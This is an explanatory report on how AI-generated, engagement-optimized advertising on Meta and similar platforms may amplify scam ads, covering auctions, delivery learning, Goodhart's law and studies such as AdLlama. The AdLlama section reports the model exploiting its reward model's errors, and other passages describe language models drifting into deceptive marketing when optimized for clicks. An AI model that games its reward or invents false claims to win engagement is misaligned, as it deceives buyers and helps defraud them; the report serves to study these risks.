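# How AI-generated ads optimized for engagement can amplify fraud

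## How online ads are generated, tested, priced and checked

Most advertising on social media is sold through an automated market. A business gives the platform text, a picture and a budget, and the platform's software decides which individual users see the ad and what each showing costs. Since 2023, the largest platforms have also offered to write and illustrate many versions of an ad and to spend the advertiser's money on whichever version people respond to most.

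Scammers buy ads in the same market as legitimate advertisers. A scam ad is a paid ad meant to take money or data from people by deceiving them. An impersonation ad is a scam ad that falsely uses the name, face or brand of a real person or organization. If software can find the wording that sells the most televisions, it may also find the wording that draws the most people into a fake investment club. It is harder to establish whether it does, and how much additional fraud results. Most of the evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta took in $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

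The advertising trade uses "ad fraud" to mean faking views or clicks with bots, so that advertisers pay for an audience that does not exist. People easily confuse this with scam ads, in which the advertiser defrauds people who see the ad. The Media Leader's *'It's not like we knowingly have bad ads'* (2026), an interview with Meta's Derya Matras, uses "ad fraud" in its headline, apparently to mean scam ads.

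### An honest ad, from draft to finished versions

The owner of a small television shop might open Ads Manager, Meta's tool for buying ads, and pick an objective such as sales. The objective determines whether the software counts clicks, messages or conversions, which are the purchases or sign-ups an advertiser wants after the click. A goal of this kind is an engagement objective.

The owner also sets a budget and a country and uploads pictures and text. Meta's Advantage+ automation can then spread the budget, look for an audience and pick where the ad can run, from the Instagram feed to Messenger (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). If the owner asks for women under 40, the software treats that as a suggestion; in practice only location and minimum age are firm limits. Excluding a single placement at campaign level removes the whole campaign from the automated tier, which gives the owner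 a reason to leave the settings alone.

The next step is to produce the creative, the trade's word for the text, image or video that makes up an ad. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a guide for advertisers who place ads through their own software, gives an example in which the advertiser writes "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price" and Meta's model returns four variants. One offers a "dream LED TV at an unbeatable price", and another promises "high-quality options". The advertiser never claimed that nobody sells cheaper or that the sets are good. Such additions are ordinary sales talk and probably do no harm when the shop is honest.

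Meta draws these suggestions from the original text and the advertiser's earlier ads and business page. It keeps the ad paused until the advertiser reviews the suggestions and turns the ad on, and it gives no warranty that they are accurate. An advertiser who objects to one suggestion has to rebuild the ad without text generation. Under these rules, a human approves every generated line, but review may well be looser in practice. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported in 2025 that Meta's creative enhancements are on by default, and that the software can produce up to 150 combinations, not all of which advertisers can preview.

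Meta offers several creative tools with confusingly similar names:

- **Flexible format** accepts up to 10 images or videos for one ad. Meta's software then picks the format for each person, a single picture for one and a carousel for another, as the advertising consultant Jon Loomer explains in *A Guide to Flexible Ad Format*.
- **Dynamic creative** takes the headlines, pictures, videos and buttons as separate parts and recombines them. Loomer quotes Meta's offer to "automatically generate combinations optimized for your audience". The parts all come from the advertiser.
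- **Advantage+ creative** alters the advertiser's material and can add new material made with AI.

Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, updated in February 2026, lists twenty Advantage+ Creative features. Most make small changes, such as cropping a picture, adjusting its brightness, translating the text or showing a relevant user comment below the ad. Meta describes five as using AI-generated material, including new backgrounds for product photos and a Spanish voiceover that sounds like the original English speaker. Advertisers who use the programming interface can accept or decline each feature separately.

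Google's nearest equivalent is Performance Max, which assembles ads from advertiser-supplied and AI-generated pieces and places them across Google's services. TikTok has Smart+ for automated campaigns and Symphony for AI-generated video.

### Review and the auction

Before the television ad runs, Meta uses software to screen it for breaches of its advertising rules. Meta cited this automated screening in its defence in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit by investors who lost money through scam ads, as the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) recounts in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*. Meta's systems also estimate the odds that an advertiser is a fraudster before the bidding starts, according to 2025 reporting by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. The company bans advertisers it is at least 95% sure are fraudsters and charges lesser suspects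 more. Scammers try to get past these checks, and many succeed.

An ad that passes can enter auctions. Meta holds one each time it has a space to fill on somebody's screen, which by the company's account happens billions of times a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Meta gives each ad a score, which it calls total value, and the marketing agency Power Digital sets out the formula roughly like this:

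**total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality**

The bid is what a result is worth to the advertiser. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will take the action the objective counts. The last term represents the ad's relevance and quality.

In a made-up example, the shop bids $20 for a sale, and Meta's software predicts a 0.5% chance that a certain user will buy. Multiplying the two gives 10 cents. A big electronics chain bids $30, but the same user has only a 0.3% chance of buying from it, which gives 9 cents. If the two ads are of equal quality, the shop wins despite its lower bid. If a new variant of the shop's text then raises the predicted chance to 0.6%, the result rises to 12 cents, the same as if the shop had kept its old text and bid $24. An advertiser would want many variants because a more persuasive one can win auctions without a higher bid.

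Advertisers seldom enter bids themselves. Loomer (2025) explains that Meta sets bids in the background and tries not to overbid, although an advertiser can still set a minimum, a maximum or a target cost per result. Loomer defends the formula by arguing that ranking ads on bids alone would let rich advertisers with terrible ads dominate, which would hurt users. That argument seems right, though incomplete. Google's display network works similarly. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* says that ads are ranked by bids, campaign goals and a quality score. Advertisers there can choose to pay only for conversions.

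The formula has no separate term for whether an ad is true. A false claim can lower the quality term if the software or users notice it, but it can also raise the action rate.

The auction can include only a fraction of the ads that might run. Rijo explains that a retrieval system named Andromeda first cuts tens of millions of candidates to thousands in the time a page takes to load, and a second model, GEM, ranks those that remain. Meta has recently added language models to this stage. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li described a system that reasons about an ad's content and a user's preferences together, whereas the older method scored every possible ad individually. Li credited a group of improvements to ad matching, including GEM, with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. Meta has chosen nearly all the viewers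 the television ad has reached by this point.

### Who controls generation, selection and delivery

Arguments about AI and scam ads tend to run three steps together.

The platform and the advertiser share control over generation, the step that produces variants of an ad. Meta's models may write the text, but the advertiser starts the process, supplies the first text and is formally responsible for approving the results. Advertisers can also write ads by hand or use another company's model, so a platform that switched off its own generator would not eliminate AI-written ads.

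The platform's software selects which ad variants get the money, based on the responses it observes. The advertiser chooses the objective, which defines what counts as a good response. PPC Land describes advertisers as having minimal or no control over which variant an individual sees.

Delivery determines which people see the ad. In what is usually called delivery optimization, the platform chooses users by predicting who will respond. Advertisers once chose much of the audience themselves. Now they set a few limits, and their other suggestions about whom to reach are what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called a "hint".

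A scammer can benefit from any one of these without the others. If a scammer writes a single ad by hand and declines every AI feature, the delivery system still tries to show it to the people most likely to respond. A scammer with a hundred AI-written ads gains little from selection if they all perform alike. Evidence that a model writes fraudulent text on request therefore does not show that selection favours such text, or that the text reaches more people as a result.

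The steps overlap somewhat, though. Meta's background generator makes several versions of a product photo and delivers the one the audience is most likely to respond to, so one feature handles both generation and selection. The creative tools that Meta introduced in 2026 also feed performance data into an advertiser's next round of ads, and the company has trained an ad-writing model, AdLlama, on records of which past ads drew clicks.

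### How far automation has gone

Use of the generation tools has grown quickly. PPC Land (2026) worked out from Meta's statements that over 9 million small businesses were using at least one of the company's AI creative tools by July 2026, up from 8 million a quarter earlier and 4 million roughly four months before that. A shop that only lets Meta extend the edges of a photo presumably counts the same as one that generates all its ads, and the figure doesn't show what share of ads or ad spending involves generated text or images.

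Revenue is a better measure of how widely whole campaigns are automated. Meta put the annual revenue run rate of its end-to-end Advantage+ products at over $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its total ad revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year at that pace, so those products accounted for a little under a third of its ad revenue.

In May 2025, in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said that for businesses that have no creative agency and just throw something together, Meta would be able to "come up with, like, 4,000 different versions of your creative", test them all and find the one that works best. The eventual aim is for a business to name its objective and what a result is worth, connect a bank account and leave the rest to Meta. In an interview with the newsletter Stratechery the same month, he said a business would not "need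 any creative" at all, as Makari reported for the trade magazine Campaign Asia.

The 4,000 was a prediction, far above the 150 combinations that trade reporting gives for Advantage+. Meta has moved towards it since. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) describes a suite, announced in June 2026, in which advertisers provide context and guidance and the platform does the rest. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes new testing mechanisms alongside the text generators. By October, marketers could also make different versions of a video by changing its length, captions or ending, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026). In late 2026, the television shop still normally supplies its own pictures and a first line of text. Budget, audience and placement decisions are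 almost fully automated for anyone who accepts the defaults, but creating the ad itself is perhaps half automated.

### What scammers sell, and how the money goes

A scammer follows the same route as the shop, with the same choice of objectives and tools. The main products are familiar ones.

Investment groups advertise stock tips or cryptocurrency trading with absurd promises, such as "95% accuracy" and daily gains of 30 to 40% in one ad from the *Bouck* case. Fake shops advertise goods that never arrive or don't match the picture. Examples in the Reuters reporting republished by The Pulitzer Prizes include designer clothes at 80% off and concert tickets that the sellers could not supply. Health scams promote bogus supplements and banned medical products.

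Scammers impersonate public figures mostly to carry out these three types of fraud, though such lists often count impersonation as a fourth. A familiar face makes an offer more credible when its numbers would otherwise make people doubt it. The ad with the 95% claim used the name of Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. Another ad in the same scheme appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television programme *Shark Tank*.

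American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* describes how investors allege the scheme worked. An ad on Facebook or Instagram led people into a WhatsApp group, where the operators coached them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. The buying pushed the price up, and the operators sold their own shares as it rose. Investors put their losses at more than $300 million, and in March 2025 federal prosecutors indicted seven people over the scheme.

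The ad's role in the scam ended when a victim joined the chat. If the scammers had chosen messages as their objective, Meta's software would have recorded a success at that moment, before any money moved, and tried to show the ad to similar people. With a fake shop, the victim pays on a website, so the purchase that counts as a conversion is also the victim's loss.

People who have lost money to fraud also seem to be targeted again. Martin Richardson, a lawyer, told American Banker that fraudsters go back to nearly all victims with "recovery scams", paid services that pretend to retrieve the lost money. Richardson is bringing a group action against Meta in Britain, so he has a stake in the matter. The lawyers in that action put the average victim's loss at £63,000, though people who join a lawsuit have probably lost more than most victims.

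The Federal Trade Commission counted $2.1 billion in reported US losses in 2025 from scams that began on social media, more than from any other way scammers reach people. The true sum is surely higher, because many victims never report. But the count also includes scams that started with a free post, a dating profile or a message from a hijacked account, which Meta calls "organic", so it cannot be used to estimate losses from scam ads.

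## When selecting for clicks favours deception

Software that ranks ads by response can favour deceptive ones even if nobody intends it, because a false promise is easy to write and may draw more clicks than a true one. Whether this happens depends first on how strongly exaggeration correlates with clicks, and a small model shows how much that correlation matters.

### Choosing among variants

Suppose a language model drafts N variants of an ad. Each has a click-through rate (CTR), which is clicks divided by showings, and a degree of exaggeration, which is how far its claims exceed what the product delivers. We measure both in standard deviations from the average draft and assume they are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and exaggeration rises on average by r standard deviations for every standard deviation increase in CTR, where r is their correlation and ranges from −1 to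 1.

Exaggeration then has two parts, one equal to r times the click rate and one unrelated to clicks. The platform picks the variant with the highest click rate. Nothing about that choice favours the unrelated part, which averages out to zero and leaves:

**expected exaggeration of the winner = r × expected maximum of N normal draws**

The expected maximum is how far, on average, the highest of N random draws from a standard bell curve lies above the mean. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.03 for four draws and 1.54 for ten. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for calculating these values, which comes to about 2.51 for a hundred draws and 3.62 for 4,000, the number of versions Zuckerberg has talked about.

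| Variants | Expected maximum | Winner's exaggeration, r = −0.3 | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | −0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4,000 | 3.62 | −1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |

If the correlation r between exaggeration and clicks is 0.3, the most-clicked of a hundred drafts is on average 0.75 standard deviations above the mean in exaggeration, a level higher than that of about 77% of the drafts. If r is zero, selecting for clicks doesn't make ads more exaggerated on average, however many variants the software tests. If exaggeration puts people off, r is negative and more testing makes the ads more honest.

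Repeating the selection matters more than adding drafts. Going from 100 drafts to 4,000 adds only a third of a standard deviation of exaggeration. If the software writes each new batch around the previous winner, and the batches stay as varied as the original, three rounds of ten variants shift exaggeration by about 1.4 standard deviations, more than a single round of 4,000 does. Meta's newer tools feed performance data into an advertiser's next round of ads, so repeated selection is probably the more realistic case.

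The model also treats each variant's true click rate as known, but the platform can only estimate it. Suppose the true rates average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. After 1,000 showings of each variant, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.3 points, and the 0.75 in the table falls to about 0.4. After 10,000 showings, it is about 0.67. A small advertiser with a hundred variants therefore gets much weaker selection than the formula suggests, unless the platform also uses data from similar ads.

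No direct measurement of r on a live ad platform seems to be public, though one would settle much of this question. *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions* (Stourm and Bax, 2014) cites a study of Yahoo's mobile news stream in which the quarter of ads with the highest click rates also had the largest share of highly offensive ads. Offensive and deceptive ads may well share a style, but they are not the same thing. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% gain in sales in tests with simulated buyers.

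The discussion so far concerns an advertiser who has a real product but drifts into overstatement. A scam ad is false in every variant, so a scammer gains from selection even when r is zero. If the drafts average a 1% click rate with the same 0.2-point spread, the best of a hundred gets about 1.5%. An honest shop that tests a hundred variants gets the same lift, so testing does more for the scammer only if fake offers vary more in appeal than real ones. That seems plausible, since only a fake shop can promise a new television for $40.

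### Why a scammer can outbid a shop

The winning variant still has to beat other advertisers' ads in the auction. If an honest advertiser bids $1.00 a click on an ad that 1% of viewers click, 1,000 views bring ten clicks and the ad scores $10. A scammer who bids $1.50 with a click rate of 1.5% scores $22.50 for the same number of views. The scammer's bid and click rate are each only 50% higher, but the auction formula multiplies them, so the honest advertiser would have to bid $2.25 a click to match the scammer's score.

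The scammer can afford the higher bid because he does not have to supply any goods. Suppose a shop makes a $20 profit on each television and one visitor in twenty buys one. A click is then worth $1 to the shop. A fake shop charges $200 for the same television and sends nothing. Even if only one visitor in a hundred pays, a click is worth $2 to the scammer, less whatever he loses to refunds, closed accounts and the cost of moving stolen money.

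In *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), the law professor Gregory Dickinson puts the cost of scamming one more person online near zero. That seems right for producing the scam but not for advertising it, because scammers pay an auction price for every extra view. When they target the same victims, they also bid against each other and push that price up, so a good part of the proceeds of fraud goes to the platform.

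Economists have debated since the 1970s whether sellers of good or bad products should advertise more. Phillip Nelson argued that sellers of good products should, because they win repeat customers and so earn more from each first sale. Richard Schmalensee replied in 1978 that sellers of bad products may advertise more, since shoddy goods can be cheaper to make. A scam is an extreme case of Schmalensee's argument, because goods that never arrive cost nothing to make.

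In *Quality Uncertainty and the Performance of Online Sponsored Search Markets*, Animesh, Ramachandran and Viswanathan studied this question in real auctions in late 2004. Yahoo then ranked search ads by bid alone, while Google ranked them by bid and click rate, roughly as Meta does now. The researchers tracked the top fifteen advertisers for each of 27 search terms over 60 days. They judged a seller's quality mainly by its website traffic and used incoming links and customer ratings as checks.

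On Yahoo, better sellers ranked higher for goods that buyers can judge before paying, such as books and televisions. But worse sellers ranked higher for services that buyers can hardly judge even after paying, such as psychics and tax advice, especially in the top positions. On Google, better sellers ranked higher in every category.

This result counts against the claim that click-weighted auctions favour bad sellers. Google's formula, which counted clicks, was associated with the better ranking, and Yahoo's, which ranked ads by price alone, with the perverse one. But site traffic is a weak measure of quality. Heavily visited sites usually have familiar names, and people click on familiar names, so Google's formula may have rewarded fame more than honesty. Impersonation ads exploit the same familiarity. The study also compared better and worse businesses, rather than businesses and frauds.

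Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*, found that search ads tended to be less safe than the corresponding unpaid results. Paid positions apparently attracted worse sites, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the ranking formula from the effect of selling positions at all.

### How delivery learns from victims

The auction example used one click rate for everybody, but Meta's software predicts a separate rate for each user. A scam ad that would lose the auction at the single rate can therefore win it for users with a higher predicted rate.

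In a hypothetical auction, a scam ad bids $1.50 per click against an honest ad that scores $10 per 1,000 views. About 3% of a susceptible tenth of users would click the scam, as would 0.2% of everyone else, for an average of 0.48%. If the software uses only that average, the scam scores $7.20 and loses every auction. If it estimates a click rate for each group, the scam scores $45 with the susceptible tenth and $3 with the rest, so it wins every auction for the people most likely to fall for it and loses all the others.

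The software learns from clicks which users are likely to respond to a scam ad. The platform first shows the ad to a mixed group, and a few people click. The software then raises its predictions for them and for users with similar histories. These users see more of the ad, and their clicks refine the predictions further. The software can also use this data to target similar ads. Banning the original advertiser doesn't remove the data, so another scammer who opens an account and runs a similar offer starts with an advantage.

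The loop depends on people continuing to click. If victims stop clicking on investment ads after losing money, their predicted click rates fall and the loop weakens. It continues when people don't realise they have encountered a scam, or when they clicked but lost nothing that time.

For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) collected the ads that 132 Facebook users each saw over three months and classified more than 32,000 of them. Problematic ads, a broad category that included scams, clickbait and gambling, made up a median of 10% of what participants saw, and some people saw over three times that share. Older participants saw more deceptive ads and more clickbait.

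Facebook's ad delivery very likely contributed to the skew towards older people, though advertisers may also have targeted them deliberately. Of the problematic ads, 22% had no specific targeting, and demographic skews persisted among untargeted ads. The study recorded who saw the ads but could not show whether earlier clicks were the reason.

### Goodhart's law, and why counting purchases is no cure

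Clicks are a stand-in for something the platform can't observe directly, such as whether people are glad they saw the ad. The general problem with stand-ins is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens, and advertising clearly shows at least two. In the regressional kind, anyone who picks the highest value of an imperfect measure also selects for its error, as the platform does in the best-of-N model. In the adversarial kind, someone with different aims exploits the measure, as a scammer does.

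How much damage follows depends on how the errors behave. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ. For ads, G could be the buyer's eventual satisfaction and ξ the part of an ad's response that has nothing to do with it. Let both be normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. If the software accepts only ads whose proxy exceeds a very high threshold m, their expected satisfaction is roughly:

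**(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m**

With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, two thirds of every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, because the goal keeps improving even as its correlation with the proxy fades among the top scorers.

But their result requires the goal to vary more than the error, and fraud may violate that condition. Suppose ads differ more in how well they deceive people than in how well they serve them, and the most deceptive ads tend to sell the worst products. If the variance in satisfaction is a = 1, the variance in deception is b = 4 and their covariance is c = −1.5, then satisfaction falls by 0.25 on average for each unit increase in the proxy.

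Selecting for a proxy can also backfire when its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than on a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers on the proxy. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the expected value of the goal falls towards zero as the proxy rises.

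Ads could plausibly be like this. There is a limit to how much an honest television ad can improve, but a fake investment club can promise almost anything. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common such tails are in practice. Their model also leaves out malicious players, so it probably underestimates fraud.

Counting purchases instead of clicks deals with clickbait, since an ad that draws curious people who leave without buying earns no credit, but it fails against a fake shop, where the purchase is itself the fraud. It may make things worse, because the software then learns which people pay. The missing parcel that would expose the fraud comes to light weeks later, usually outside the ad system, in a bank dispute or a complaint. Acquisti's *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* similarly argues that the higher click rates of targeted ads in general mainly show that people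 spend less effort searching, and are little evidence of whether buyers end up better off.

The victim's loss is an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the deal between advertiser and platform. Zoë Abrams and Michael Schwarz proposed charging search advertisers for harm to users, and *Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types* (Bax, 2019) extends the rule to display ads. The auctioneer subtracts the charge from the bid before multiplying by the click rate. In the example above, the honest ad would win if the scam alone were charged more than about 83 cents a click.

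Most display platforms rely on prohibitions. Stourm and Bax point out that if annoying ads work better, advertisers will go as far as the rules allow. The same logic applies to exaggeration, and automated testing would presumably find that limit faster than a copywriter would.

### What holds deception back

Users can hide or report an ad, which can lower its quality score. In the auction example, the resulting penalty would have to exceed $12.50 per 1,000 views to change the winner.

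A platform has some reason to set penalties that high. PPC Land describes a Google Research model in which bad ads hurt the platform over time by making users less likely to click on later ads. There is some evidence of this effect. When Google cut the number of ads on mobile search by more than half in 2013, click rates rose by up to 4% within ten weeks, according to Stourm and Bax, but the cut also reduced revenue substantially in the short term. Google also penalises some frustrating ads directly. Search Engine Land's *New Google Ads prediction model scores landing page navigation* reports that search ads leading to hard-to-navigate pages now appear less often. A competent scammer can avoid this penalty by building a page that is easy to navigate.

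Reports work especially poorly against fraud because victims tend to complain after the scam has succeeded. Accurate ad targeting also removes the sceptics who would have complained early. In the example of the susceptible tenth, nine users in ten never see the ad. Dickinson likewise argues that precise targeting makes scammers harder to detect.

People can also refuse a bad offer. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can invest in quality or in clickbait tricks, both of which raise engagement. Users refuse anything whose tricks outweigh its quality, so a creator who uses more tricks must also supply more quality. The researchers found that tricks and quality also rise together in Twitter data.

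Even with that restraint, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, and can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. The restraint barely applies to scams, because the model assumes that users can judge what they are getting before they accept it, and a fake shop makes its money from people who can't.

The core of Nelson's argument is that advertisers who plan to stay in business have a reputation to protect, but this prevents less deception than it might seem to. Ski resorts depend on returning customers, yet Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, found that resorts report substantially more fresh snow than comparable government sources. The gap is wider at weekends, when exaggeration is probably most profitable, and at resorts that seem to have more to gain from exaggerating.

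Competition between resorts had little effect on exaggeration. But in an earlier version of the study, Zinman and Zitzewitz report that exaggeration fell sharply once an iPhone app let skiers share conditions in real time, especially where reception was good. A scammer who abandons an account every week has no reputation to lose, but quick warnings between users could still make the next ad less effective.

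Rhodes and Wilson (2018), in *False advertising*, show that false claims can influence even rational buyers, and that under some conditions the best policy still permits some of them. The firms in their model overstate the value of products that exist, so the result gives little reason to tolerate outright fraud.

Finally, honest sellers have the same tools. If testing raises every ad's click rate by half, every ad's bid-times-click score also rises by half, and the ranking doesn't change if quality scores are equal. Ad delivery also helps honest sellers, perhaps more than anyone else. A maker of left-handed scissors can reach the few people who want them. Each showing then brings more sales, so the firm can outbid a scammer for their attention.

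Whether scams take a larger share of ads depends on whether scammers or established sellers improve faster. Scammers have high margins and can promise anything, while established sellers have familiar names, long sales records and returning customers. We can't tell from theory alone which advantages are larger. Even if scams keep the same share of a growing ad market, more people will see them, so the harm can still grow.

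## Experiments with ad-writing models

Theory does not settle how strongly exaggeration correlates with clicks in real ads. Researchers have begun to test this by training language models to write text that gets clicks, sales or agreement. In experiments on real users, they have mostly counted responses. When they have checked for false claims, they have mostly used simulated buyers.

### AdLlama, an ad writer trained on clicks

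*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta built and tested AdLlama, an ad-writing model. AdLlama works inside Text Generation, the Ads Manager tool that suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can run up to five versions.

Meta released the tool's first model in November 2023. Engineers had trained a small version of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's language model, to imitate rewrites by a version ten times its size, without using any click data. The larger model's rewrites were creative but contained more invented material, so a second version of the tool's model also learned from rewrites by human contractors. Meta therefore knew that invented details were a problem before it trained the tool on clicks.

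AdLlama started from that second version. To learn what gets clicks, the team used data from an older feature that lets advertisers enter several texts of their own for one ad. The picture, title and targeting stay the same, so most of the difference in CTR between two texts should come from the wording. Some may come from the audience, since Meta's delivery system can show different texts to different people.

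In each pair of texts, the team marked the one with the higher CTR as the better one. They used about 7 million such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any text a score. The scores translate into a chance of winning:

**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the actual winners score higher. On pairs it had not seen, the finished reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, only a little better than guessing at random. However, the texts in many pairs probably differed very little.

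The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. AdLlama rewrote ads, the reward model scored the rewrites, and training pushed AdLlama towards this goal:

**maximize: reward(x, y) − β × divergence − α × length(y)**

Here x is the advertiser's text and y is the rewrite. The divergence (Kullback–Leibler) measures how far AdLlama's choice of words has moved from the starting model's, and penalizing it keeps the text fluent. The length penalty is included because the model tended to write too much without it. The weights β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

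The formula has no term for truth. Suppose a shop writes "LED TVs for $300" and the model generates "LED TVs for $300, free delivery", although the shop charges for delivery. If the addition raises the reward by 0.4 and the two penalties by 0.1, training favours it. The divergence penalty probably limits invented claims somewhat, because the starting model was trained on rewrites of existing ads, but it penalises true additions as much as false ones.

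Jiang and colleagues trained on English ad texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views. The published supplement reports no other filter, so the texts were apparently not screened for truth. The ads had presumably passed Meta's ordinary review, but many scam ads pass it too. Training the reward model on pairs of texts from the same advertiser limits the damage. The model can learn which of two pitches for a fake investment club works better, but it isn't trained on direct comparisons between scams and honest ads. It could still apply what it learns from scam pitches to an honest shop's text.

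When AdLlama was trained for too long, its rewrites became repetitive or irrelevant even as the reward kept rising, because the model had started to exploit the reward model's errors. The team therefore chose an earlier version, using a second reward model and a small round of human ratings. Human raters would notice gibberish, but they would have no reason to object to a false claim of "free delivery" unless they knew the shop.

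The field test ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 US advertisers. Meta gave a random half of them AdLlama and the rest the second imitation model. CTR was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be small. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variants each (19.9 versus 16.8), while the number of ads stayed the same.

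Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and the click-through rate covers all their ads meant to prompt a response, regardless of who wrote the text. The effect on text that AdLlama wrote may therefore be larger than 6.7%. Both groups had an AI tool, so the test doesn't show how AdLlama compares with a human copywriter.

Jiang and colleagues report no measure of deception, complaints or refunds. They chose clicks over purchases because purchases are rarer and so give noisier data. Their list of goals that a future model should balance against clicks includes creativity, following the advertiser's instructions and variety across the platform, but not accuracy. A gain of 6.7% could come from clearer sentences, bolder promises or both.

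### What Meta has built since

It is unclear whether AdLlama still writes text for advertisers in late 2026. Meta has also described a second method, which steers the language model from outside without changing the model itself. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reports three campaigns that used this method, two by email and one by push notification.

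The system prompts an off-the-shelf language model for five new versions of a human-written text. A small model trained on the advertiser's past tests ranks them. The language model then uses the ranking to write a critique and five more versions. People review the best candidates, and a live test gradually shifts traffic to whichever performs best.

The published prompts call for versions that "would perform better" on the chosen engagement measure and, in the second round, for the model to "push the creative further". None of them mentions accuracy, so the human reviewers are the only check on it.

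In the largest campaign, an email to 5.1 million people, the system tested 40 AI-written texts against 10 written by humans. The best AI text had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one, and the top six were all AI-written. But because there were four times as many AI texts, one of them would usually rank first even if both sets were equally good, and AI texts would take all of the top six places about a quarter of the time. Of the 50 texts, 22 beat the average human one, and the published rankings imply that at most half of the AI texts did.

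The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from the number and spread of its attempts, as in the best-of-N selection model. Most of the selection happened in the live test, where the ad the ranking model scored highest finished 43rd of 50.

Lee and colleagues measured engagement but not sales or accuracy. An open rate is an especially weak sign of satisfaction because people decide to open an email before reading it.

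### Personalised ads on Meta's platforms

A language model can also write a different ad for each audience, which might help a scammer approach pensioners and students differently. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested such tailoring with real ads on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom.

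Researchers had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) write ads for articles in *The Guardian*, aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people over 55. The models tailored the text in one of three ways: changing the tone (linguistic personalisation), bringing in a theme the group might care about (conceptual), or stressing whatever in the article might appeal to the group (contextual). The researchers then chose the best ads for a single travel article and manually removed anything misleading, so the study did not measure deception.

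For each group, the researchers ran the three tailored ads, a general AI-written ad and a picture without text for three days, at €20 a day each. Tailoring did not consistently increase likes, comments, shares and saves. Among older adults, changing the tone significantly reduced them.

However, the test was too small to rule out a modest gain. About 2,400 people saw the general ad across the four groups, and a fifth of them responded, so a difference of less than about 2.3 percentage points could not be distinguished from chance. A gain as large as AdLlama's would be about 1.4 points in this test.

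El Fraihi and colleagues also argue that Meta's system favoured the tailored ads, because in each group a tailored ad had the lowest cost per response or tied for it. This seems weak evidence, since the differences were mostly a cent or two. Meta's testing tool also selects who sees each ad within that ad's share of the audience, so the results combine the effects of text and delivery.

A separate experiment dealt with delivery on its own. The researchers set no target audience beyond the country, ran 30 identical copies of each ad for 12 hours and compared who saw them with who saw the picture alone. In four cases, the text moved delivery by six to eight percentage points:

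| Ad text | Group measured | Picture alone | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone adapted for women | Men | 62.7% | 54.4% |
| Article details chosen for young adults | Ages 18 to 24 | 40.9% | 49.1% |
| Tone adapted for over-55s | Ages 55 and over | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| Theme added for over-55s | Ages 55 and over | 14.1% | 7.9% |

An advertiser can reach more women or more young people by changing only the ad's wording. This would help a scammer because the targeting settings would still look neutral to an investigator.

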